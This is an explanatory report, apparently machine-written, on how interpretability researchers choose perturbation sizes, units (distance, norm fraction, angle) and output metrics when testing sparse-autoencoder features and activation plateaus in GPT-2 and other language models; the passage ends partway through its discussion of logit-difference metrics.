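# Choosing output metrics and perturbation sizes when measuring how sensitive a language model is to changes in its activations

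## What a perturbation test on a sparse-autoencoder feature measures

In a perturbation test, a researcher changes one of a neural network's internal states by a known amount, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how much the result changes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use these tests to find which internal directions of a language model affect its predictions. Much of the recent interest comes from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into thousands of parts. Many of these parts look meaningful to a human reader, and a perturbation test is one way to check whether they also affect the model's predictions.

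The language models here are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers did most of this work in 2024, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds its output to them. The running total for each token is the residual stream, and the vector at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into the probability that each token comes next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution.

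A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on activations. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a long list of activities fᵢ(x), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one unit-length direction dᵢ for each entry in the list, plus a constant vector b, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

An SAE feature is one direction dᵢ together with its activity. The SAE is trained to keep the rebuilt activation x̂ close to the original activation x while using few active features. The average number of features active on a token is called L0, which might be between 30 and 100 out of about 20,000 features. x̂ never matches x exactly, and the difference x̂ − x is the reconstruction error.

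This training procedure does not depend on what later layers do with an activation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, worry that an SAE might therefore pick out a concept because it is frequent in the dataset, even if the model does not use it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that the logical AND of every pair of inputs can be read from the activations of a wide enough one-layer network with random weights. Later computation need not use any of these ANDs, so finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model uses it.

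### Adding, ablating, replacing

The basic test is short to write down:

x → x + αd

The researcher runs the model once unchanged and once with the base activation x replaced by x + αd, where d is a direction of length 1 and α is the step length, and compares the two runs. Repeating the comparison for many values of α gives a response curve.

Testing a feature this way means setting d = dᵢ and choosing α freely. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) chose features that were not active anywhere in the text, so their perturbation adds a feature that was absent.

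Ablation sets an active feature to zero, replacing x with x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ. The step length is no longer the researcher's choice but depends on the feature's activation on that token. On most tokens the activation is zero, so there is nothing to ablate. If the researcher zeroes the feature inside the SAE and uses the decoder's output as the new activation, the measured effect combines the ablation with the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding back x − x̂, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction before ablation, removes the error's contribution.

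Ablation and addition can give quite different results for the same feature. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cites Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's finding that ablating a feature changed the model's performance much more than doubling its activity did. Both perturbations move the activation by the same distance, but in opposite directions.

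Replacing the whole activation x with its reconstruction x̂ tests the SAE as a whole, not any single feature. The perturbation is the reconstruction error, so the change in the output measures what the SAE fails to capture.

### What to compare a feature with

Any large enough perturbation will change the output, so a feature's response curve means little without a baseline curve. The baseline is usually the curve for a random direction, and there are two common ways to choose that direction.

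An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere in activation space. To make a covariance-matched random direction, the researcher estimates the mean and covariance of real activations, draws two random vectors from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, subtracts one from the other, and scales the difference to length 1. The result tends to point along directions in which real activations vary.

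The choice of baseline direction matters because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Heimersheim and Mendel found GPT-2 small much less sensitive to isotropic perturbations than to covariance-adjusted ones, and concluded that isotropic perturbations are not a good baseline. Lee and Heimersheim found the same ordering with the covariance-matched directions defined above. An SAE feature that changes the output more than an isotropic direction does has therefore passed only a weak test.

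### Why feature directions should stand out

Superposition is the theory behind the expectation that moving activations along a true feature will change the output more than moving them along a random direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions when each feature is rarely active. The features then interfere with each other, and the network needs nonlinear steps to filter out the interference.

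A later layer can read how active feature j is by taking the dot product of x with dⱼ. This would give the exact activity if all feature directions were at right angles, but 20,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so other active features interfere with the reading. Two random directions in that space have a dot product of about 0.036 in size (1/√768). One overlap of that size is harmless, but a hundred active features, each with activity 1, add up to an error of roughly 0.36 in the reading for a feature that is not active.

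Hänni and colleagues constructed networks by hand that compute with features in superposition, and found that the error from interference can grow exponentially from layer to layer. To control it, they alternated the computing layers with "error correction" layers, which preserve the features but reduce the interference. With these layers, a network of width d can emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5 and considerable depth. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes an earlier construction whose errors also grew too large over multiple layers.

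All of this concerns networks that people designed. Trained examples of computation in superposition are very recent and tiny. *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* describes a trained network that computes 100 functions with a single layer of 50 neurons. It leaves open whether anything like error-correction layers appears in deeper networks.

Suppose real language models do have such a mechanism. A push of length α along one true feature changes that feature's reading by α. A random push of the same length changes a typical reading by 0.036α, and even the most affected of 20,000 features by only about 0.14α. If the correcting layers erased every change below some fixed threshold, a random push would have to be about seven times as long as a push along a true feature before any change survived. This rough estimate assumes randomly placed features and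 a sharp threshold, and a trained network may have neither. But it suggests that small pushes away from a real activation should have little effect, so the response curve should start with a plateau. It also suggests that the plateau should end at a shorter length for pushes along true features than for random pushes.

### The 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested both predictions in a July 2024 post that they labelled an interim research report. Heimersheim ran the experiments at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with advice from Mendel, who also co-authored the theory.

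The inputs were 10-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream only at the last token, just before layer 1 (the second of twelve layers, since numbering starts at 0). He measured the change in the next-token distribution with KL divergence, which measures how far the perturbed distribution is from the original over the whole vocabulary. He also measured the L2 (straight-line) distance and cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed activations at a late layer.

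He moved the activation in two ways. In "straight" mode, he added the direction in growing amounts, up to a step as long as the base activation. In "sphere" mode, he rotated the activation towards the direction while keeping its norm constant, and recorded the angle, from 0° to 180°.

The first experiment applied the same kind of perturbation to real activations and to random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Around real activations, KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, while around random vectors it began to rise immediately. The plateau around real activations is fairly wide, since a 40° rotation moves an activation a straight-line distance of about two thirds of its norm.

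The second experiment always started from a real activation and varied the direction of the perturbation. Heimersheim had no SAE features in this study, so he used directions from the base activation towards the activation of an unrelated text, which he called "poor man's feature directions". The difference between two real activations should involve a couple of hundred features, while a random direction spreads over many thousands. As predicted, perturbations towards other real activations left the plateau earlier than random ones. The angle at which KL divergence first passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though he noted that the histograms looked less convincing than the curves.

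He also blended a real direction with two random ones in varying proportions. The model was most sensitive to the real direction alone, but this test explored only two of 768 dimensions.

In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note that he was less confident in the sensitive-directions result, because his random and real directions both ran from the base activation to a target. Both therefore contained the negative of the base activation, which he thought might explain much of the gap between them. He did not revise the plateau result in the note.

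The plateau has held up better, with some qualifications. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the starting-point comparison in nearly the same setup, with 1,000 perturbations of each kind, and again found flatter response curves around real activations than around random vectors. They also observed that late-layer L2 distance rises gently and roughly linearly at first, then steeply. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, used a bigger model, GPT-2 Large, and moved between the activations of two prompts that differ only in their last token. Some pairs gave a clear plateau, and others gave an almost straight line. Plateaus are therefore common, but a given prompt may not show one.

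### Does a plateau show error correction?

A commenter on the 2024 post argued that the results provide little evidence about superposition, because two much more ordinary assumptions would produce them: the model behaves correctly on normal text, and correct behaviour seldom depends on small variations in the input. For example, if one exam question is preceded by different sets of worked examples, the activations will be close but not identical. The right answer is the same each time, so a model that gets it right cannot be very sensitive to the difference. That gives a plateau around real activations. Random vectors correspond to no text, so nothing in training would have made the model stable around them.

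The second assumption is that the model reads information along particular directions. In a high-dimensional space, almost every random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to any given one of these directions and hardly changes what the model reads from it, while a perturbation along the direction changes it a lot. The model is therefore more sensitive to perturbations along these directions than to random ones. Neither step of this argument requires the model to have more features than dimensions.

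Heimersheim agreed that his results could not tell superposition from its absence, but replied that the commenter had described what a good model should do without explaining how the network does it. The gap between real and random directions vanished when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the layers in between must contribute to it. Consistent with this, Shinkle and Heimersheim later found that the plateaus disappeared when they held fixed the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately), while fixing the attention blocks had little effect. This locates the damping in the MLP blocks, but one would expect to find it there with or without superposition.

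The objection seems right about plateaus. Even Hänni and colleagues, who had the most to gain from plateaus, call them only "weak evidence" of error correction. The objection is much weaker against perturbation tests on SAE features, because such a test needs only the commenter's second assumption. If the model reads along a direction, pushing along it should affect the output more than pushing in a random direction, whether or not there is superposition.

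A newer experiment goes after the part of the prediction that the 2024 work could not isolate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compare a push along one candidate feature with a push along a blend of two. They rotate an activation at an early layer, read the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer, and note when the response crosses a set level. Call the components of the blended push at that moment u and v, and call the amounts that each direction needs on its own u₁ and v₁. They then fit the exponent p in

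(u/u₁)ᵖ + (v/v₁)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, a blend of the two directions reaches the threshold at the same rescaled size as a pure direction, and neither pure direction is special. If p is above 2, the blend needs a larger perturbation. As p grows without limit, the two directions' thresholds become independent.

On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, SAE features gave an average p of 2.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.47. Directions built from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" gave 2.42. Isotropic random directions gave 2.03, and averaged differences between unrelated real activations gave 2.05. The matched-sentence result held in five other models, but the SAE result comes only from Gemma-2-9B and the 33 most active features of one SAE.

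An exponent of 2.28 implies that, for two equally sensitive directions, an even blend needs a push about 4% longer than either direction alone. With fully independent thresholds, the push would have to be 41% longer. The preference for pure directions is statistically clear but small. The authors think this measurement understates the preference because candidate directions only approximate the real features. In a toy network where they knew the features, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately away from those features.

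This is better evidence than the plateaus, but it does not prove superposition either. A network with fewer features than dimensions and a soft threshold on each feature would also give p above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may be learned robustness. They also report that, in preliminary work, searching for directions with a high p found some that do not otherwise behave like features. A low exponent is therefore stronger evidence against a candidate feature than a high exponent is for it.

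### The choices an experimenter has to make

The formula x → x + αd leaves most of the experiment unspecified. The experimenter must also choose the unit for the step (a distance, a fraction of some quantity, or an angle), the range of step sizes, the metric for the change, where to apply that metric, and how to average over tokens, texts and features. The four perturbation studies below, all co-authored by Heimersheim, each made these choices differently.

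| Choice | Heimersheim and Mendel | Giglemiani and colleagues | Lee and Heimersheim | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Fraction of the base activation's norm, or angle | Distance | Distance | Angle |
| Range | 0 to 1, or 0° to 180° | 0 to 50 | 0 to 101 | Up to the angle where the response crosses a threshold |
| Main metric | KL divergence and L2 distance | L2 distance | KL divergence | L2 distance |
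| Read-off point | Output or a late layer | After the last layer | Output | Second-to-last layer |
| Averaging | Mostly curves for single prompts | Distributions over 1,000 perturbations | Mean over about 2 million tokens | Median over 30 prompts |

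## Units of step size: distance, fraction of the path, norm and angle

These studies state step sizes as distances, angles and fractions of a norm. A distance of 10, a fraction of 0.18 and an angle of 10° can describe the same perturbation or three quite different ones, depending on the length of the base activation and the direction of the step.

### The units and their formulas

The simplest unit is the step length α in x → x + αd, where d is a unit vector. This length is a Euclidean distance, measured on whatever scale the model's activations have.

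Dividing by the norm of the base activation gives a relative step, r = α/‖x‖. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this unit. (In activation steering, researchers add a direction in order to change how a model behaves, so they face the same choice of step size.) The formula is

x → x + r‖x‖d

with r running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides by the average norm at the layer instead. Every token then gets a step of the same length, whereas the formula above gives longer steps to tokens with longer activations.

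Interpolation requires a target activation T:

x → (1 − t)x + tT

Here t is the fraction of the path covered, from 0 at the base activation x to 1 at the target T. The formula adds t(T − x) to x, so the step length is t‖T − x‖, and a more distant target means a longer step for the same t.

Rotation keeps the norm constant. If e is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to x, a rotation by the angle θ is

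x → cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖e

and it moves the activation a straight-line distance of 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2). This is the "sphere" mode of Stefan Heimersheim's 2024 experiment. His "straight" mode uses the relative step r.

For an SAE feature there is also the feature's own activity. Multiplying the activity by k gives

x → x + (k − 1)fᵢ(x)dᵢ

so k = 0 is ablation and k = 2 is doubling. Clamping sets the activity to a fixed value c on every token, for example to some multiple of the largest activity that the feature reaches in a dataset. The step is then (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ. Take a feature with an activity of 8 on the current token and a maximum of 40. Ablating it and doubling it each move the activation by 8, while clamping it to twice its maximum moves the activation by 72, which may well be more than the norm of the activation itself.

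A feature's activity equals a distance in activation space only if its decoder direction has length 1 and the SAE works on unscaled activations. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lets decoder directions take any length and rescales the activations so that their average norm is √n, where n is the number of dimensions. Anthropic converts the decoder directions back to length 1 for analysis, but the activations stay rescaled. With 768 dimensions, √n is 27.7, so if the original activations had an average norm of 56, an activity of 1 would correspond to a step of about 2 in the original space.

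### A worked conversion

According to Giglemiani and colleagues, 56 is the typical norm just before layer 1 of GPT-2 small. A step of length α perpendicular to an activation of that norm turns it by an angle θ with tan θ = α/56. If the direction makes some other angle φ with the activation, the formula becomes

tan θ = α sin φ / (‖x‖ + α cos φ)

The table applies these formulas to several perturbations. The two rows on ablation and doubling assume that the rest of the activation is perpendicular to the feature.

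| Perturbation of an activation with norm 56 | Step length | Fraction of norm | Angle turned | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular step of 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 10° | 57 |
| Perpendicular step of 50 | 50 | 0.89 | 42° | 75 |
| Rotation by 42° at constant norm | 40 | 0.71 | 42° | 56 |
| A quarter of the way to a target of equal norm, 40 away | 10 | 0.18 | 10° | 53 |
| Halfway to the same target | 20 | 0.36 | 21° | 52 |
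| Ablating a feature with activity 20 | 20 | 0.36 | 21° | 52 |
| Doubling the same feature | 20 | 0.36 | 16° | 66 |

For small steps, the units nearly agree and are easy to convert, but for large steps they differ substantially. Turning the activation by 42° takes a step of 50 along a perpendicular direction but only 40 by rotation, because the perpendicular step also makes the activation a third longer. A perpendicular step of any length turns the activation by less than 90°, whereas a rotation can turn it by up to 180°. The right-hand ends of a straight response curve and a rotation curve therefore show the model's response under different conditions, even if both curves come from the same direction.

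With a base norm of 560, a perpendicular step of 10 turns the activation by 1°, and a step of 50 turns it by 5°.

### Layer normalisation and growing norms

The angle matters because of how a transformer layer takes its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes the usual design as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and Fₗ stands for that layer's attention and MLP blocks. The blocks compute their output from a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the layer adds that output to the original. Norm is either layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, or RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting anything. Learned weights then rescale each coordinate.

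Both versions give practically the same result for x and 2x, so a step that only lengthens the activation leaves the next layer's output unchanged. A perpendicular step changes the layer's input by an amount that depends on the angle. A step of 10 from a norm of 56 therefore has the same effect on the next layer as a step of 100 in the same direction from a norm of 560. Consistent with this, Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, cites an experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja in which angular perturbations damaged language modelling far more than magnitude perturbations of matched size.

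The norm still has some effect, since each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream. If a perturbation doubles the activation's length without turning it, the next layer adds the same output as before, but that output now counts for half as much relative to what was already there. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out what happens in the extreme case. It writes the final residual stream after a push as

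h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation at the perturbed layer, v is the direction of the push, and R(α) collects everything that the later layers add. Because each layer normalises its input, R(α) stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. With a long enough push, αv swamps the other two terms, and the final activation points along v whatever the text was. A response curve at very large steps therefore says little about how the model processes the original text.

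The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. If the norm in GPT-2 small starts at 56 and grows by a factor of 4.3, a step of 10 perpendicular to the activation turns it by 10° at the first of these layers and by 2.4° at the last.

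The stream's norm can be even larger just before the final normalisation. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that the root mean square of the coordinates there is 22.0 in a GPT-2 model, 8.9 in a Qwen2.5 model and 0.70 in a Llama 3.2 model. The norm is this value times the square root of the number of dimensions, so it is about 610 for the GPT-2 model if that model is the small one. A step of 10 would turn that activation by less than 1°.

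Differences between models can be larger than differences between layers. The last Llama 3.2 figure is 31 times smaller than the GPT-2 figure. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), the typical difference between a model's activations for one category of clinical text and another had a median length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. A step length that steered the Qwen model was about 2% of the median length in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 generated answers, against 12 for a random direction. Anyone who looked only at the step length would have concluded that the direction did nothing in Gemma. A step of 0.55 times the median length changed 118 answers in Gemma. That step has a length of about 367 in Gemma and about 10 in Qwen.

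The same confusion appears in work on SAE features. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers with coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. It attributes the gap mainly to the two SAEs' different conventions for decoder direction length. But its steering formula divides each decoder direction by its length, so the coefficient is already the step length and those conventions cannot explain the gap. Given the measurements above, a more likely reason is that Gemma has larger residual stream activations.

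*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally report steering coefficients in raw activation units, without adjusting for the model. It recommends stating the step as a fraction of the residual norm, because the norm grows with model size. The recommendation is sound, but the norm does not always grow with model size. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model has a norm about 37 times that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so an experimenter has to measure the norm rather than guess it from the number of parameters.

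Depth does not reliably predict the angle produced by a step of fixed length either. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes several newer designs that limit how much the activation norm grows with depth. One of them, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each layer's normalised input by a factor that shrinks with depth. Another, Peri-Norm, normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. In such a model, the angle might shrink much less between an early and a late layer than it does in GPT-2 small.

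Norm growth may explain only part of the difference in sensitivity between layers. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with SAE features and found that large coefficients degraded performance at early layers, while later layers generally gave better results. It attributes this to the norm growing with depth. But if the norm grew only by the factor of 1.5 that *Intrinsic Structure* measured in the same model, the same coefficient would rotate an early activation by at most about 1.5 times as much as a late one. Early perturbations also pass through more layers, each of which can amplify or damp them, and no choice of unit removes that difference. Comparing layers at equal angle is therefore fairer than comparing them at equal length, but the result still does not measure a property of the direction alone.

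Within one layer, norms vary much less. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer texts in eight models. In later layers, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 0.146 times their mean in every model. If the standard deviation is 0.1 times the mean and the mean is 56, a perpendicular step of 10 turns most activations by between 9° and 11°. At such tokens, dividing by the token's own norm, as in the first formula, therefore gives much the same result as dividing by Raj's layer average. The first token of a sequence often has a much larger norm than the rest, so the two results can differ a lot there.

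### A fraction of what?

A norm measures how far an activation lies from the zero vector. Real activations share a large common part, so the distance between two of them can be much shorter than either norm. Giglemiani and colleagues report a mean distance of about 40 between two real activations, compared with the norm of 56. Heimersheim reports about 50 for nearly the same setup. A relative step of 1 would therefore be somewhat longer than the distance to an activation from an unrelated text.

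The mismatch is worse in other settings. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model along the differences between its average activations for emotional and neutral inputs. At the three layers used, the residual norms were about 244 to 391, while these differences were only 33 to 59 long. A step of one full norm would have been roughly seven times as long as the differences. The paper rejected the norm as its unit because such a long step was expected to produce degenerate text instead of a graded change in behaviour.

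Stating a step as a fraction of a natural difference, as in *Clinical Concept Centers*, avoids this. It is also easy to interpret, because a step of 1 is as large as the change in the model's activations when the input actually changes category. However, someone has to choose the categories, and the differences between category averages are shorter than those between single texts because averaging removes variation within a category.

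*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measures step size in units of σ, the standard deviation of the model's activations along the chosen direction. It recomputes σ for each task because activations at a questionnaire token are distributed differently from those at a decision token. A step of 2σ is then about equally unusual for every direction, but its length varies with σ.

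If two real activations in GPT-2 small typically lie 40 apart, the variance summed over all 768 dimensions is about half of 40², or 800, which is about 1 per dimension. A step of 10 along an isotropic random direction is then around ten standard deviations, but only a quarter of the distance to another real activation. The same step is fewer standard deviations along a covariance-matched random direction, where activations vary more. Comparing the two baselines at an equal number of standard deviations would therefore give the isotropic one a shorter step. Isotropic directions already have the weaker effect at equal length, so this choice of unit alone would widen that difference.

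### Absolute and relative steps in GPT-2 small

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether an activation built from SAE features would act like a real one. They ran the experiment with two units of step size, and some of their rankings changed with the unit. Their setup was nearly the same as Heimersheim's, and they measured the effect by the L2 distance after the last layer.

They moved each base activation towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5, for a total distance of 50. They recorded the step at which each response curve rose most steeply, which was one of several markers they tried. A low step number means the model's late activations change early in the perturbation.

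There were four main kinds of target, with 1,000 perturbations towards each:

- Real activations came from other, randomly chosen prompts.
- Random points came from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations.
- "Synthetic-baseline" activations started from the features active in the base activation. The researchers replaced each one with a feature that is active about equally often, and kept the activities.
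- "Synthetic-structured" activations also copied the geometry. The strongest new feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the strongest original one, which is the average similarity between two real activations once the SAE's constant vector has been subtracted. Each remaining feature then stood at the same angle to the strongest one as its counterpart in the base activation.

An appendix adds "synthetic-random" activations, with features picked at random, and a version of the structured ones that drops the 0.42 condition.

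They compared each synthetic target with the real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A low value means the jump in the response curve comes at about the same steps as for real targets.

They then repeated the comparison with interpolation, so each perturbation ended exactly at its target and step 50 was always an even mixture of base and target. The table gives their results in both units. The last column is this report's rough estimate of the distance to the target, calculated by dividing the average length at the jump by the average fraction of the path at the jump.

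| Target | Mean step, absolute | KS, absolute | Mean step, relative | KS, relative | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 | 40 |
| Random | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 | 40 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 | 39 |
| Synthetic-random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 | 46 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 condition | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54.5 | 0.17 | 46 |

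With absolute steps, the structured activations come much closer to real behaviour than any other synthetic kind (0.11), and the randomly assembled ones are furthest from it (0.39). With relative steps, the structured activations worsen to 0.22 and the random ones improve to 0.19, making the random ones closer to real behaviour than both main synthetic kinds.

The paper's appendix says that in the relative setup both structured and baseline activations outperform the randomly assembled ones, but its table shows the opposite. The gap between 0.19 and 0.22 is too small to be strong evidence, since the paper gives two figures for the same comparison with baseline activations, 0.28 in the main text and 0.31 in the appendix. The gap between 0.19 and 0.27 is harder to explain as noise. Either the table or the sentence in the appendix seems to be wrong.

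The estimated distances may explain why the ranking changed. The estimate is 40 for both real and random targets, matching the paper's own figure, so the method seems good enough for this purpose. The randomly assembled activations lie about 46 away. A more distant target takes more absolute steps to reach, which is enough to make the jump come later. Much of the structured activations' advantage in absolute units may therefore reflect where they lie rather than how the model responds along the way. The researchers make the same point about the baseline activations, which also lie further away than the structured ones.

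With relative steps, swapping the base and target retraces the same path in reverse when both are real activations. If each path has one sharp jump, the average position of the jump should therefore be close to the middle whatever the model does. The observed average is step 51.7. The researchers interpret the clustering of jumps between steps 30 and 70 as evidence that the model treats a 30% admixture of another activation as noise. The clustering may well show that, but the central average is not further evidence for it.

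The jump comes later for random points than for real activations in both units. Real and random targets have similar average distances, so changing the unit does not shift one relative to the other as it does for the synthetic kinds. But in relative steps the standard deviation of the jumps towards real activations falls from 10.3 steps to 7.4, while that for random points hardly changes (10.3 to 10.5). The two distributions therefore overlap less, and the KS statistic rises from 0.44 to 0.62. By contrast, the claim that the model is sensitive to the geometric relations among SAE features depends heavily on using absolute steps.

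### Ablation against doubling

Jack Lindsey's experiment, also in the *Circuits Updates*, used the feature's own activity as its unit. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature he took a sample of tokens on which it was active, multiplied its activity by 0 or by 2, let the last layer run, and recorded the average increase in the model's loss. He also ran random perturbations, each the same length as the corresponding ablation.

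Lindsey concluded that the model responds to features significantly more than chance would predict, though he called the results preliminary. The gap between ablation and doubling, mentioned earlier, is the finding relevant to units. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, he also found that damping a feature affected the output distribution almost as strongly as ablating it.

Ablation and doubling have the same step length, fᵢ(x), so length cannot explain why ablation does more harm. Their angles differ, as the conversion table shows, because ablation shortens the activation and doubling lengthens it. With an activity of 20 in a norm of 56, ablation turns the activation by 21° and doubling by about 16°, so the next layer gets a larger change from ablation. This difference matters only for very strong features; at an activity of 5, the angles are 5.1° and 5.0°.

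For most features, then, the difference must come from how the model uses them. An active feature usually reflects something true of the text, which doubling the feature exaggerates and ablating it removes. The sign of a perturbation can therefore change the result considerably, so a report that gives only the size is incomplete.

Setting the step size as a multiple of a feature's activity also gives different features pushes of different lengths. That is reasonable for measuring how much the model relies on each feature at its actual strength, but it is a poor way to test whether the model is inherently more sensitive to one direction than another, because a strong feature may have a larger effect simply because its push is longer. Lindsey dealt with this by matching the length of his random perturbations to that of each ablation.

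### What each unit makes comparable

| Unit | What it holds fixed | What can still differ | Comparison it makes fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | Distance moved | The angle, especially between layers and models | Different directions at one layer of one model |
| Fraction of the norm | Distance relative to the activation's length | Distance relative to real differences between activations | The same kind of direction at different layers or in different models |
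| Fraction of the path | Mixture of base and target | Distance moved | Targets that lie at different distances |
| Angle at constant norm | Angle, norm and relative distance | How much activations vary in that direction | Directions, layers or models, without effects of a changed norm |
| Multiple of activity | Proportional change in the feature | Distance, from feature to feature and token to token | Features at the strengths they have in real text |
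| Standard deviations | How unusual the step is | Distance | Directions along which activations vary by different amounts |

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the calibration of additive steps, unlike that of angles, depended on the scale of the residual norm in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. This partly supports using rotation for work across models. But rotation became much more damaging to the model's ability to predict text at angles large enough to produce high scores for the target concept, so keeping the norm constant does not guarantee a realistic activation.

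The choice between distance and angle also came up in a dispute about SAE reconstructions. Giglemiani and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token distribution more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance. A commenter on Gurnee's post tried to replicate this on the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and of Pythia-70M, but matched the cosine similarity to the original vector instead of the distance. At one place, the attention output of GPT-2 small's first layer, the random replacement changed the distribution more, with a KL divergence of about 2.6 compared with 0.46 for the SAE reconstruction.

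Matching by cosine similarity can disadvantage a random baseline, because the random step may have to be longer than the SAE's error to reach the same angle. An isotropic random step is nearly perpendicular to the activation and lengthens it, while an SAE reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original. If the reconstruction error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as it would be for a least-squares fit, a perpendicular random step has to be 11% longer than the SAE's error at a cosine similarity of 0.9, and twice as long at 0.5.

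That may not be what happened here, however. In a related test, the commenter also kept the perturbed norm close to that of the SAE reconstructions. The distance between the original vector x and the replacement x′ follows from their norms and the angle between them:

‖x′ − x‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2‖x‖‖x′‖ cos θ

If the replication fixed the norm in the same way, matching the cosine similarity also matched the distance, so the choice of unit cannot explain the reversal. The commenter thought both results were correct and that the size of the error explained the difference. At this layer the SAE's reconstructions had a low cosine similarity with the originals, and the effect of random noise there rose steeply as the similarity fell. The SAEs and the place in the model also differed from those in Gurnee's main experiment, so the comparison did not cleanly test either explanation. It does suggest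 that an SAE reconstruction can do more harm than random noise when the error is small and less when it is large, which a comparison at a single error size would miss in any unit.

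## KL divergence, loss and logit changes as measures of output change

After choosing the size of a perturbation, the experimenter needs to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Most studies use KL divergence, the change in loss, or the change in the difference between two logits. These metrics can give very different results for the same perturbation. For example, the loss can stay the same while a lot of probability moves between tokens other than the correct one. A logit difference can also grow in proportion to the perturbation while KL divergence stays near zero.

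### What each metric measures

Let p be the model's original next-token distribution and q the distribution after the push. The model computes p from its logits z with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding 1 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. A change in one logit therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the other logits changed. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the raw logit of the right answer a "somewhat unprincipled" metric, though they find it tends to work in practice.

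Taking the difference between two logits removes the constant:

zₐ − z_b = log(pₐ / p_b)

The logit difference between two tokens is the model's log-odds between them, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out. A standard test sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", after which the model should predict Mary rather than John. An increase in logit(Mary) − logit(John) moves the model towards the right answer. The metric doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens. It also doesn't change when both names' logits rise by the same amount, which can happen when a part of the model only detects that a name should come next.

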